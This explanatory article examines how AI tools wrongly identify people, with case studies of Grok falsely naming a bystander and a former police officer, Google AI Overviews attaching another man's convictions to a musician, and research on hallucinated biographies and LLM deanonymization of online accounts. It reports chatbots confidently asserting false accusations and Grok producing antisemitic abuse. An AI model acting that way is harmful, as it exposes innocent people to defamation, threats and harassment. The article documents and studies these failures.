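"Enhancing" a blurred photograph is similar to unmasking but milder, because the software has some information about every part of the face, though too little. Suppose a face in a security video is 32 by 32 pixels and a user wants a sharp 512 by 512 version. The software must turn each original pixel into 256 new ones, choosing among a great many patterns that average out to the same color. *HonestFace* (2025), which proposes its own restoration method, explains that this leaves many plausible answers and pulls restored faces away from the person's true appearance. *HDRFace* (2026) reports the same problem in its own hardest cases, where the restored faces had slightly shifted eyes and the wrong beard or hair.

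After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the FBI released security camera images of a suspect in sunglasses, and people used AI tools to try to get a clearer view of him. One result circulated widely as a surveillance photograph, though Cooper and Farid describe its facial features as almost entirely fabricated. According to Gizmodo, the booking photograph of the man later arrested looked so unlike the altered images that some people were confused. Such an altered image may point to an innocent lookalike or lead a witness who knows the real suspect to rule him out.

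Viewers can easily spot errors in an AI-enhanced picture only when they know what it should show. A tool that sharpened a photograph of President Trump in September 2025 added a large lump to his head and failed to draw an accurate American flag on his hat. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* describes an enhanced video frame in which one officer's hand covers the place where another's head should be. When the picture shows a stranger, viewers can't tell that the jaw is wrong, because any ordinary jaw looks right.

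### How a chatbot names someone in a photograph

A chatbot that accepts pictures normally names a person without the database, similarity score or optional threshold that face search software uses. An encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model processes along with the question, and the model writes a likely answer. A name can come from a caption inside the picture, the post above it, the replies below it, or an article that the retrieval software has fetched. If the person is famous, the training data may have included their face beside their name. If none of these sources supplies the right name, the model can still hallucinate a name.

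After the attack at Bondi Beach on December 14, 2025, Grok misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander who had wrested a gun from one of the attackers. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described a verified video of him doing so as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. Grok separately identified al Ahmed in a picture as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN among its sources. Users also shared a Grok reply that falsely called a photograph of a bloodied survivor staged.

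The hostage answer cited CNN, which made it look researched, although the chatbot had not checked the face itself. Photographs of the hostages were widely published, and a competent comparison of al Ahmed's face with the right one would very probably have ruled out the match.

In another answer, Grok credited the rescue to a man who did not exist. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1307*, the name reportedly came from a fake news article. This error is easier to explain than the others, since retrieval supplied a false name and the model repeated it. The cause of the palm tree and hostage errors remains a guess. xAI answered AFP's questions only with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies." Grok also mislabeled another scene from the attack as cyclone footage, and corrected this only after a user pressed it to look again.

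A mistaken answer is more dangerous when it names a private person and supplies a way to reach them. In July 2025 a user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman in a video. Grok tagged an X account as hers, falsely accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods, and then used the surname on the account as a pretext for antisemitic remarks. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that what appears to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021, so the woman could not have been talking about the floods. The tagged account appeared unrelated to her and has since disappeared.

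NPR did not establish how Grok arrived at that account, but it reported that a recent update had instructed the chatbot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. That instruction might explain the abuse, but not the choice of account. Checking the video's date would have shown that the accusation was false even if Grok had named the right woman.

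### How well current models recognize people

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether openly available models that read pictures could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score 50 percent, and several models scored almost exactly that. The best model averaged 81 percent over six sets of photographs, against 97 percent for a dedicated face recognition program. When the two pictures were taken 30 years apart, the same model fell to 66 percent, while the dedicated program scored 98 percent.

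Larger models were not reliably more accurate. In one family of models, the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored lower than the version with 7 billion. Accuracy also varied by race. On a separate set of photographs sorted by race, the model with the best overall average was right about 77 percent of the time for white faces and 60 percent for Black faces. The dedicated program scored 99 and 98 percent for the same groups.

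The models in that test are now old, and licensing terms on the photographs kept Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial ones. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) included two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found much room for improvement on 5,000 questions about faces. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the scores are hard to compare with those of face recognition software.

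*Mandela-Bench* (2026) covers more recent models and uses famous images, some of them doctored. By its count, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized the subject in 391 of the 594 cases involving people, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so in 414. These conditions are favorable, because a model can remember a celebrity from thousands of captioned photographs but has probably never seen a captioned picture of the woman in a viral video. None of these tests measures how often a commercial chatbot gives a private person the wrong name, which is the rate that matters most to people like the owner of the tagged account.

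The wording of a question may add to the risk. *Mandela-Bench* paired 40 recognizable faces with wrong names, on the suspicion that a yes-or-no question about identity encourages a model to agree. Users who already have a suspect's name tend to ask this kind of question.

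## How language models attach false claims to a real name

A chatbot can make a false accusation without a photograph. When someone types a person's name, the answer may give that person a job, a lawsuit or a conviction that is not theirs. Sometimes the model has almost no information about the person and writes a typical biography instead. Sometimes it combines details about two people with the same name. When the software has fetched web pages, the model may misreport a page or accurately repeat a false one.

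### Inventing a biography

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with questions about their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. They asked a leading open model for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Without searching the web, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title and year for his doctoral dissertation, though each title was plausible for a computer scientist with his interests.

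One explanation begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, which produces a base model. Some of what the model learns, such as spelling, follows patterns that it can apply to new cases. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name or occupation, so the model can learn it only from a text that states it.

Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species, about one in five of the next birds should belong to a species not yet on the list. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears there only once, perhaps in an obituary, then about 20 percent of the birthdays that come up next will belong to people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model that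 imitates the text will write a date for them anyway, and the date will nearly always be wrong, so the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The birthdays seen once only indicate how many others are missing, so a model could memorize every one of them and still have this error rate.

The exact result, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

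where s is the share of training statements whose subject appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays E is 364. With a billion statements and s at 20 percent, the second and third terms take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves 19 percent minus δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small in a base model, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

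The proof assumes that every training statement is true and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text contains errors and phrases the same fact in many ways, which should raise the model's error rate. An earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and "I don't know" answers. As a remedy, they suggested having the model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built only from the training text.

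The bound applies to base models, which companies train further before releasing them as chatbots. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after the later training because most of the tests developers compete on give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

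The formula fits birthdays better than criminal records. Whether someone has a conviction is a yes-or-no question with a single wrong answer, so E is 1, the second term is 2 and the bound rules nothing out. Most people have no convictions, so a model that guessed by the odds would answer no. Something else must therefore lead chatbots to invent them. One likely cause is a question that assumes a conviction, such as what someone was convicted of. The model then only has to add a court, a date and a sentence, which are as arbitrary as birthdays. Another cause may be the training text, because a private person who appears in the news at all often appears in a crime report. Both are conjectures. False claims can also appear alongside correct details, as when ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, as a convicted murderer but gave his home town correctly.

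Language models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components that people can try to interpret. Some components responded to athletes or films that the model could recall facts about, and others to names it could not. By changing these components, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about a name it knew, or invent attributes for a name it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the components in a base model, but the same components controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that the later training reused an existing mechanism.

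If a language model uses a signal of familiarity to judge whether it knows about a person, it may sometimes invent claims because that signal is wrong. A common name, or one that resembles a celebrity's, could register as familiar even though the model has no facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues showed that artificially creating this false signal is enough to make a model invent claims, but their result does not show how often the error arises on its own.

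Asking the chatbot whether it knows the person is a weak check. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested models' reports about their own knowledge and concluded that these reports reflect how well known such a name would usually be rather than what the model can recall.

### How often models are wrong about little-known people

Li and Shi also measured how many people the models could state correct facts about. They asked 36 models one question about each of 4,685 people and things. Each question gave the name and a short description, such as a job and employer, and offered "unknown" as a possible reply. Another model judged whether each answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the question. A person's score is the share of the 36 models whose answers passed this test.

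Winners of the Nobel Prize and the leading prizes in mathematics and computing scored near the top. Working researchers averaged 0.40. Gold medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, meaning only about one model in eight gave any accurate, specific information about them, and people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card averaged 0.09. Invented people scored 0.02 or less. Most private people lack the public achievements and web presence of the medalists and engineers, so a typical private person probably scores close to the invented ones.

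A low score means that the model has no information about the person. It does not show that the model made false claims, because a refusal and a false biography both count as failing to recognize the person. Whether the model refuses or invents a biography depends on its training and on how the user asks.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the errors models make when asked to name people. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. The error score for each paper is the number of wrong names plus the number of missing names, divided by the number of different names that appear in either the model's list or the real one. If a paper has three authors and the model gets two right and invents a third, there are four different names, one wrong and one missing, so the score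 is 50 percent.

The error rate was above 98 percent for rarely cited papers and below 37 percent for the most cited. The pattern held for all three models and in all eight fields. The high rate for rarely cited papers matters because most papers are rarely cited. Among the 1.9 million papers from which the sample came, the median was seven citations, and 37 percent had two or fewer.

These rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would see, because the instructions told the models to return only names, which discourages answers such as "I don't know." Newer models have replaced all three, but the relation between rarity and error should persist.

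Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a choice of answers, the results suggested that the models had often stored something about obscure papers but could not produce it unaided. In open models, the researchers also found that internal activity before the first word of an answer indicated how common the paper was. Kalai's birthday theorem covers facts that a model never saw, and these experiments suggest that models also fail on facts they saw too seldom to recall.

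*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compared unaided recall with reading on a harder task, deciding which of two scientists fits an ambiguous description. The test had 2,925 questions and allowed no outside tools. In one condition the models received only the two names, and in the other they also received a profile of each scientist.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles |
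|---|---|---|
| Claude, low effort | 23.9% | 0.17% |
| Claude, high effort | 6.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 10.6% | 0% |
| Gemini, low effort | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini, high effort | 3.2% | 0% |
| GPT, low effort | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT, high effort | 10.3% | 0% |

Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT only a little and Gemini not at all. Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors for every model. This is a strong argument for retrieval, but the profiles in this test were correct and each was labeled as belonging to one person, whereas search results for a name are not sorted by person.

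These studies show that models have little or no information about most people and are often wrong when pressed to answer. None of them measures how often questions about a private person lead to a false claim of wrongdoing, and that rate remains unknown.

### Merging two people with one name

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, became famous in Canada in the 1990s. He was due to play on December 19, 2025, at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, when he learned that its leaders had canceled the concert. They had read online, falsely, that he had convictions for sexual offenses. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the claim came from a Google AI Overview, the AI-written answer above the search results, which had mixed his biography with that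 of another man with the same last name. MacIsaac's only public record of legal trouble is a cannabis possession case from more than two decades ago, which ended in a discharge.

The overview also included the false claim that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac told Global News, in *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, that the claims came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada. If so, the articles could all have been accurate, and the overview's only error could have been linking them to MacIsaac.

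The First Nation apologized publicly. In a letter to MacIsaac, it called the episode "mistaken identity caused by an AI error," and in a public statement quoted in Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*, it said it had based its decisions on an AI-assisted search. MacIsaac chose not to reschedule immediately because he doubted that the correction would reach everyone who had seen the claim. He performed elsewhere a few days later and, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM, was afraid for his safety as he went on stage.

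Google's correction did not immediately cover every search. After MacIsaac complained on social media, searching for his name alone stopped producing an AI biography. But The Globe and Mail found that adding a town connected with the other man still brought up a summary saying that MacIsaac had been "convicted of sexual assault." That summary later disappeared too. A Google spokesperson said that the company uses such examples to improve its systems when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context."

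The town shows why this error is hard to fix one query at a time. A person can use a town to tell two namesakes apart, but retrieval software treats it as another search term and returns more pages about the man who lives there. The model then has to write one description from pages that share a surname. Unless it compares ages, places and occupations, it may treat them all as being about the same person. Those details should have made it easy to separate a 50-year-old musician living in Ontario from a man with convictions in Newfoundland.

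In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million. He alleged that the AI Overview was both a defectively designed product and a false publication, and that Google should have known it could return untrue information. He also alleged that Google was responsible for the foreseeable repetition of the false statement that led to the cancellation. He sought punitive damages on the ground that Google had neither contacted him nor apologized. He argued that a company should not be less liable for a statement because software it created and controls made it.

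National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that lawyers were watching the case to see whether the legal protection for links would cover a summary that Google writes itself. Search engines have relied on *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory statement is not publishing it, unless the link repeats or endorses the statement. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, thought that this protection would be hard to extend to Google's own summaries. Earlier in 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal had ordered Google to pay a businessman $1.5 million for continuing to index a link to a false accusation after he had disproved it, but Winkler said that the ruling depended on Quebec's Civil Code and might carry little weight elsewhere.

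MacIsaac's lawsuit ended with a notice of discontinuance on July 29, 2026, before any court decided the point. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice gave no reason, as is usual, and that neither side answered questions. Either a settlement or the cost of continuing could explain the withdrawal. When the error first appeared, MacIsaac said he could not afford a case that might take years.

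MacIsaac is a public performer, and he received help and corrections that a private person would seldom get. Lawyers from around the world offered to help him, national newspapers printed the correction, and by May 2026 Google's summaries described the mistake. A search about the other man's crimes returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The warning still keeps MacIsaac's name next to the offenses, though only to deny the link.

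This error could happen to anyone who shares a name with someone else, and in one respect private people are more vulnerable to it. A summary attached another man's crimes to MacIsaac even though thousands of web pages discuss his music. Someone who barely appears online may share a name with a person who appears there only because of a conviction. A summary of that name will then be mostly about the conviction, perhaps with a true detail or two from the private person's staff page that makes it seem to describe them.

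Private people are also less likely to find out. MacIsaac learned of the claim because the First Nation told him why it had canceled. He wondered whether he had lost other bookings for the same reason, including one in Mexico, but could not know. A landlord or employer who types in an applicant's name and reads something similar can choose somebody else without explaining why. MacIsaac told the National Post that he had sued partly for people who are less well known, since the larger question was whether this could happen "to Joe Smith or whoever else."

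### Misreporting a cited page

An answer can also cite a source for a claim that the source does not contain. James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google told users that he was serving a life sentence without parole "according to Wikipedia," although the Wikipedia article did not say this. Keene says the claim is false, and no court has yet ruled on the facts. The complaint describes similar statements in 2026, the latest from late September, long after Keene says he told Google they were wrong.

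If the allegation is accurate, correcting Wikipedia could not help Keene, because the error was not there. The model may have merged him with another man. The television series *Black Bird* dramatizes Keene's time in prison with a man whom investigators suspected of several murders and who is serving a life sentence at Butner, North Carolina. According to the complaint, an AI Overview in June 2026 described Keene himself as serving a life sentence there. An article that discusses both men could supply all the details for that mistake, along with a correct link.

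Models also produce false summaries of documents they have not read. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described a lawsuit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, though the lawsuit did not mention him. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports a German case over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams.

The scientist test suggests that current models rarely misread a short, clear profile, since six of the eight model settings made no errors. Summarizing search results is harder, because the model may draw on several long pages selected by the company's ranking software and may also add something from its training. If a search engine had the same error rate as Claude at low effort in that test, one in 600, a million summaries about people would contain about 1,700 errors.

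### Repeating a rumor

In the remaining case, the model accurately repeats a false source. The Bondi Beach answer that named a nonexistent rescuer reportedly came from a fake news article. The risk is greatest in the first hours after an event, when there are no court records or careful reporting yet and most of the pages and posts that contain the name are guesses. A person passing on a guess may add "I heard" or "apparently", but a model asked for a direct answer can drop those words.

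A model can also learn a rumor during training. Kalai and colleagues note that training text contains many factual errors and that base models can reproduce them. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is unlikely to remove a false story about a private person, because nobody at the company knows that the story exists.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model repeated a rumor or invented one. On June 29, 2025, a gunman killed two firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho. The next day an X user posted screenshots of Grok's answers, according to which the dead suspect had been arrested for assault in 2024, pleaded guilty and been ordered to stay away from his family. One account that repeated these claims drew 1.8 million views. In the PolitiFact fact check *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, Tuquero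 (2025) rated them false. The sheriff's office had searched national records and found no criminal history, only five minor contacts with local police over trespassing and welfare checks. Officials in Arizona, where the suspect used to live, found no cases either.

Tuquero treats the answer as a hallucination, and its details support that view, because a typical report of an assault would include a weapon, a charge and a plea to a lesser charge. But Grok draws on posts from X, where people were already speculating about the suspect, so the story could have come from an earlier post. The claim about a court order may have a separate origin. News reports described an order against one of the suspect's relatives, and Grok could have misread one and attached the order to the suspect. These explanations are guesses without a record of the posts and pages that Grok fetched, which xAI could publish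 to settle the matter. Outsiders could at most search for the claims in posts older than Grok's answer, and finding none would not rule out a deleted post.

### Naming the author of an anonymous text

The errors described so far start with a name, but people also ask software who is behind an anonymous text or account. If the answer is wrong, someone is accused of writing something they didn't.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models identify the owners of online accounts. They report recall, the share of accounts whose owner the system names correctly among those whose owner it could have found, and precision, the share of the names it gives that are correct.

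In one test, an AI agent that could search the web tried to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. All of them had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It therefore identified 67 percent of the users, and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25 and 52 percent, and between 72 and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Among 33 scientists who had given anonymous interviews, it appeared to name 9 correctly and 2 wrongly and gave no name for 22, but the researchers had to judge these matches themselves and were not certain of them.

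At 90 percent precision, one in ten identifications names the wrong person. The 25 wrong names in the Hacker News test would be hard to rule out by inspection, since the agent picks people who match the account's stated job, city and interests. Face search has the same problem with lookalikes.

The number of candidates also matters. Suppose software compares an anonymous account with everyone in a pool and returns each person who scores above a fixed threshold. It finds the true author 60 percent of the time and wrongly returns one in 100,000 of the others. The table gives the results for 1,000 accounts whose authors are all in the pool.

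| People in the pool | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 10 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 1 million | 600 | 10,000 | 6% |

As in a face search, precision falls only because a larger pool contains more strangers. A test on 1,000 people therefore reveals little about the same system's accuracy across a whole country.

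Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to Hacker News accounts to measure how much recall falls when an operator raises the threshold to keep precision steady as the number of candidates grows. With 1,000 candidate accounts, their best method found 68 percent of the correct matches at 90 percent precision. With 89,000, it found 55 percent. Extending the trend, they estimate about 45 percent for a million.

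Results also depend heavily on how much a person has written. In a test that used only movie discussions on Reddit, with 9,781 candidates, the system found 8.5 percent of users at 90 percent precision and 2.8 percent at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, it found 3 percent of people whose two sets of posts had only one movie in common and 48 percent of those whose posts had ten or more in common.

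Most of these tests were easier than real life in one way, because the right answer was always there to find. An angry reader trying to identify the author of an anonymous post may be looking for someone who left no other trace online. The Hacker News agent gave a wrong name for about 7 percent of the accounts. Suppose it did so equally often for accounts whose owner cannot be found, and that only 100 of 1,000 accounts have an owner who can be. It would then name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly, so more than half of the names it gave would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated system should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about their test subjects. Even if that holds, correct names become rarer when fewer owners can be found, while wrong names do not.

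## How wrong names spread and turn into harassment

Grok answers in public, so anyone reading the thread can copy a wrong answer, repost it or act on it, whereas a wrong answer in a private chat reaches one person, who may do nothing about it. In June 2026 social media users, and then Grok, falsely named Christi Hill, a former police officer in southern England, as one of the officers who had handcuffed a dying student, and within two days she was in a safe house.

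### The Christi Hill case

On December 3, 2025, Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, in Southampton. Digwa told the police that he was the victim of a racist attack, and officers handcuffed Nowak, who died soon after midnight. Hill, who was falsely identified as an officer in the case, had left the local force, Hampshire Constabulary, in April 2024. The people who accused her also accused a former colleague, Tristan Parsons, who was still an officer. Devlin, Nguyen and Rhoden-Paul obtained evidence that he was out of the country at the time of the murder (*Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for safety'*, BBC).

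The accusations began six months later. On Monday, June 1, 2026, a judge sentenced Digwa to life in prison, and that night the police released video of the arrest from an officer's body camera. The force did not name the officers involved, and people looking for names found an old photograph of Hill and her colleague together. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* traces the pictures to articles that the Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, had published about the pair's nomination for a national bravery award. It is not known why people settled on that photograph.

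Hill told the BBC that she first learned of the posts at about 3 a.m. on Tuesday, when notifications started arriving, and that it was "an onslaught from the beginning". Her Full Fact interview, *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, describes a slower start, with one or two derogatory comments that didn't worry her, then thousands of people four to five hours later. In both accounts, the false identification had reached a very large audience by about the time most officials started work.

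Grok named both of them that same Tuesday, in posts that BBC journalists saw. V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026), which carries a Sky News report, quotes the start of one. Grok attributed the names to "public reports and identifications" and added that a third officer was unidentified. *Police officers in hiding and false images* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the false posts appeared on Facebook, X and Instagram in several languages, and that some passed a million views. People also linked Hill to a still from the video, doctored to give an officer a claw-like hand.

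Strangers wrote that Hill should not be alive and called on others to find her family. Also on Tuesday, Mahmood, the minister responsible for policing, told Parliament that an officer unconnected to the case, whom she did not name, had received death threats and had moved to protect himself and his family (*Home Secretary response to Henry Nowak case*). The Police Federation (2026) said the same day that people had published officers' personal details, including a home address.

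On Wednesday Hill posted a denial on LinkedIn. By that evening, when she spoke to GB News, the police had moved her to a safe location. On Thursday Grok posted that it had "incorrectly named" her and had made a "mistake in visual identification". Its earlier false post had apparently been removed by then. Hill told the BBC that the correction was not good enough given the chaos Grok had caused.

The official corrections were vague. Hampshire police said that people were sharing names that were "simply not true", but readers could not tell which names were false. Hill told GB News that she had asked the force to clear her by name, using her photograph if necessary, and had heard nothing back (Tomlinson, 2026, *'Absolute onslaught!' Misidentified police officer in Henry Nowak case*). On Wednesday the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), asked people to stop speculating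 but did not clear anyone. Metro's *‘I was called a murderer and predator over Henry Nowak’s death* (2026) reported that by Friday the police had still not announced that Hill was not involved. The Police Federation did confirm this by name, but only because Full Fact asked it to.

Police have a reasonable argument for staying silent, because if they deny each wrong name as it comes up, people can work out the right names from the ones they do not deny. The argument is weak in Hill's case, since confirming the date she left would not have revealed who was at the scene. She told Metro that if the police had released the evidence at the start, she would not have been in the safe house.

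On July 1 the IOPC announced that the two officers who had arrived first were under investigation for potential gross misconduct. It did not name them.

### Whether the posts or the chatbot came first

The posts almost certainly came before Grok's first reply. Metro and Tomlinson both describe accounts seizing on the photograph before the accusation grew, and Metro reports that Grok picked the accusation up from them. Grok's false post fits this order, since it cited identifications that already existed. None of these reports gives the hour of Grok's first reply, so it is unclear whether a handful of people or thousands believed the story when Grok joined in.

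Grok's later explanation of "visual identification" suggests that the chatbot matched the officers in the video to the photograph, whereas its original post pointed to what other people had said. The explanation is poor evidence of what the software did two days earlier, because a chatbot asked why it made a mistake generates a plausible reason, as it would for any other question.

Grok's effect is also hard to measure. The false posts spread on Facebook and Instagram too, where Grok does not reply to users, and nobody has reported how many people saw its answers. The male officer might have had to move even without them. But Hill, who watched it happen, said that Grok's answers were "fuelling the fire". They particularly affected people who doubted the names and asked Grok whether they were right, because a confident yes could remove that doubt.

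### Chatbots as fact-checkers

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) noted that X users had adopted Grok as a fact-checker, although that was not its main purpose. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had put to Grok and found that users mostly wanted information or verification. The study then looked up the same posts by number in the public records of Community Notes, X's crowd-written correction system, and found only 7,745 of them, about 11 percent.

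Community Notes is slower by design. A registered contributor writes a short note on a post that seems misleading, and X shows it to everyone only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that at least one user had asked Grok about.

| Outcome for the 29,294 posts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No note written | 24,729 | 84.4% |
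| Note written but none displayed | 3,597 | 12.3% |
| Note displayed when the researchers collected the data | 968 | 3.3% |

Grok answered 30,390 questions about the same posts, or roughly thirty for every post with a displayed note. Of the 968 posts that displayed a note, only 55 did so before the first user asked Grok about them. This is a strict test, because a note that appeared a minute after the first question counts as late. Users may also be less likely to ask Grok about a post that already has a note, which would keep posts with fast notes out of the sample. Even so, in the first hours of a rumor, a user will often find an answer from Grok but no note.

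Popular posts attracted more notes, but those notes were seldom displayed. Posts with at least one written note received 33.6 percent of all likes in the sample, while posts with a displayed note received 5.3 percent.

Community Notes mainly adds context to misleading posts, and a post without a note carries no endorsement. Grok, by contrast, will label a post true, and it did so for 50.7 percent of the posts in the study, weighted by likes. Someone who posts a false accusation can therefore get public confirmation from Grok that Community Notes would hardly ever provide.

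That 50.7 percent counts Grok's verdicts whether or not they were right. To measure accuracy, professional fact-checkers would have to rate a random sample of the same posts. Collections of errors can't measure it because their compilers went looking for errors, but they do show how people use the answers. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that in July 2025 Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. Users repeated the answer and demanded that X flag the genuine picture as misinformation. During the 2026 Iran war, Grok misdated footage of a strike on a primary school. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) found that people often took such answers as confirmation and passed them on.

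### How the platform makes it worse

ASL19 also found that Grok's answers changed with the wording or language of the question. This inconsistency matters more when the replies are public. Suppose a chatbot names the wrong person in one answer out of ten and otherwise declines to name anyone. If 50 people ask, there is a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9^50) that at least one of them gets the wrong name. On average, five people would have a screenshot of the wrong name to share, and the other 45 would have nothing to post. A chatbot that usually declines to name anyone can therefore appear to everyone else on the platform to have identified a culprit.

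X's ranking then shows people more of what others react to. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argues that this model has greatly increased the incentive to post sensational material. Users who pay also get extra visibility. An accusation that shows someone's face draws angry replies, and replies that dispute it may count as reactions too, so people who try to defend the victim can spread the post further.

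A few very large accounts can spread a wrong name more than the ranking does. Elon Musk, who owns X and has about 240 million followers there, responded to a post about the male officer by asking when "this scumbag" would go to prison. Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel point out in *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’* that he had the wrong man. Musk asked as if the identification were settled, so his followers were arguing about the punishment.

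Deleting the original post does not remove the copies. Grok's false post about Hill had apparently disappeared by Thursday, but anyone who had taken a screenshot could still share it, and a screenshot has no link to the post where a correction might appear. Screenshots also spread to other platforms. Grok's Thursday correction on X did not reach someone who had seen the accusation only on Facebook in German.

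Grok can also rely on its own answers, because its retrieval software fetches recent posts and some of them may quote Grok. Suppose ten people have posted a guess when the first user asks. Grok confirms the name, and in the next hour forty people repost or paraphrase its answer. When the next user asks, the software can find fifty posts with the same name, forty of which repeat Grok. The evidence is still whatever the first ten people had, perhaps one guess among them, but the name appears to have five times as much support. A reporter would ask each person where the name came from, but a language model that receives fifty short posts can't easily tell unless each one gives its source.

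A developer could make the software ignore posts that mention the chatbot, but that filter would still miss paraphrases and text inside images. There is no direct proof that this loop operated in Hill's case. Grok cited "public reports and identifications", so it was relying on what others had written, but it is unclear whether any of those posts came from people who had asked Grok first. The same uncertainty applies to the false name in the Minneapolis shooting.

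### Why late corrections fail

The following figures are invented for illustration. A false post gets 100 views in its first hour (hour zero), and the number of new views doubles every hour after that. Each view comes from a different person, and everyone who sees the post believes it. The last column shows how many people stay misinformed if a correction appears at that point, stops the post from spreading and reaches a tenth of those who saw it.

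| Hour | New viewers | Total viewers | Still misinformed after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 270 |
| 2 | 400 | 700 | 630 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 2,790 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 6,300 | 5,670 |

About half of the people who see the post in its first five hours see it in the fifth, so each hour of delay roughly doubles the damage. A correction at hour five would have to reach 90 percent of viewers to leave as few people misinformed as a correction at hour two that reached 10 percent. Few corrections reach that many, because they are duller than the accusation and the ranking software won't necessarily show them to the same people.

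No real post keeps doubling for long, since at this rate the total would pass the world's population by hour 26. Growth slows because most of the people likely to see the post have already seen it, and a correction after that prevents very little. Grok's correction came about two days after Hill's first notifications. On the Friday, Hill agreed that the police had "missed the boat" on clearing her name, although she thought the situation was starting to improve.

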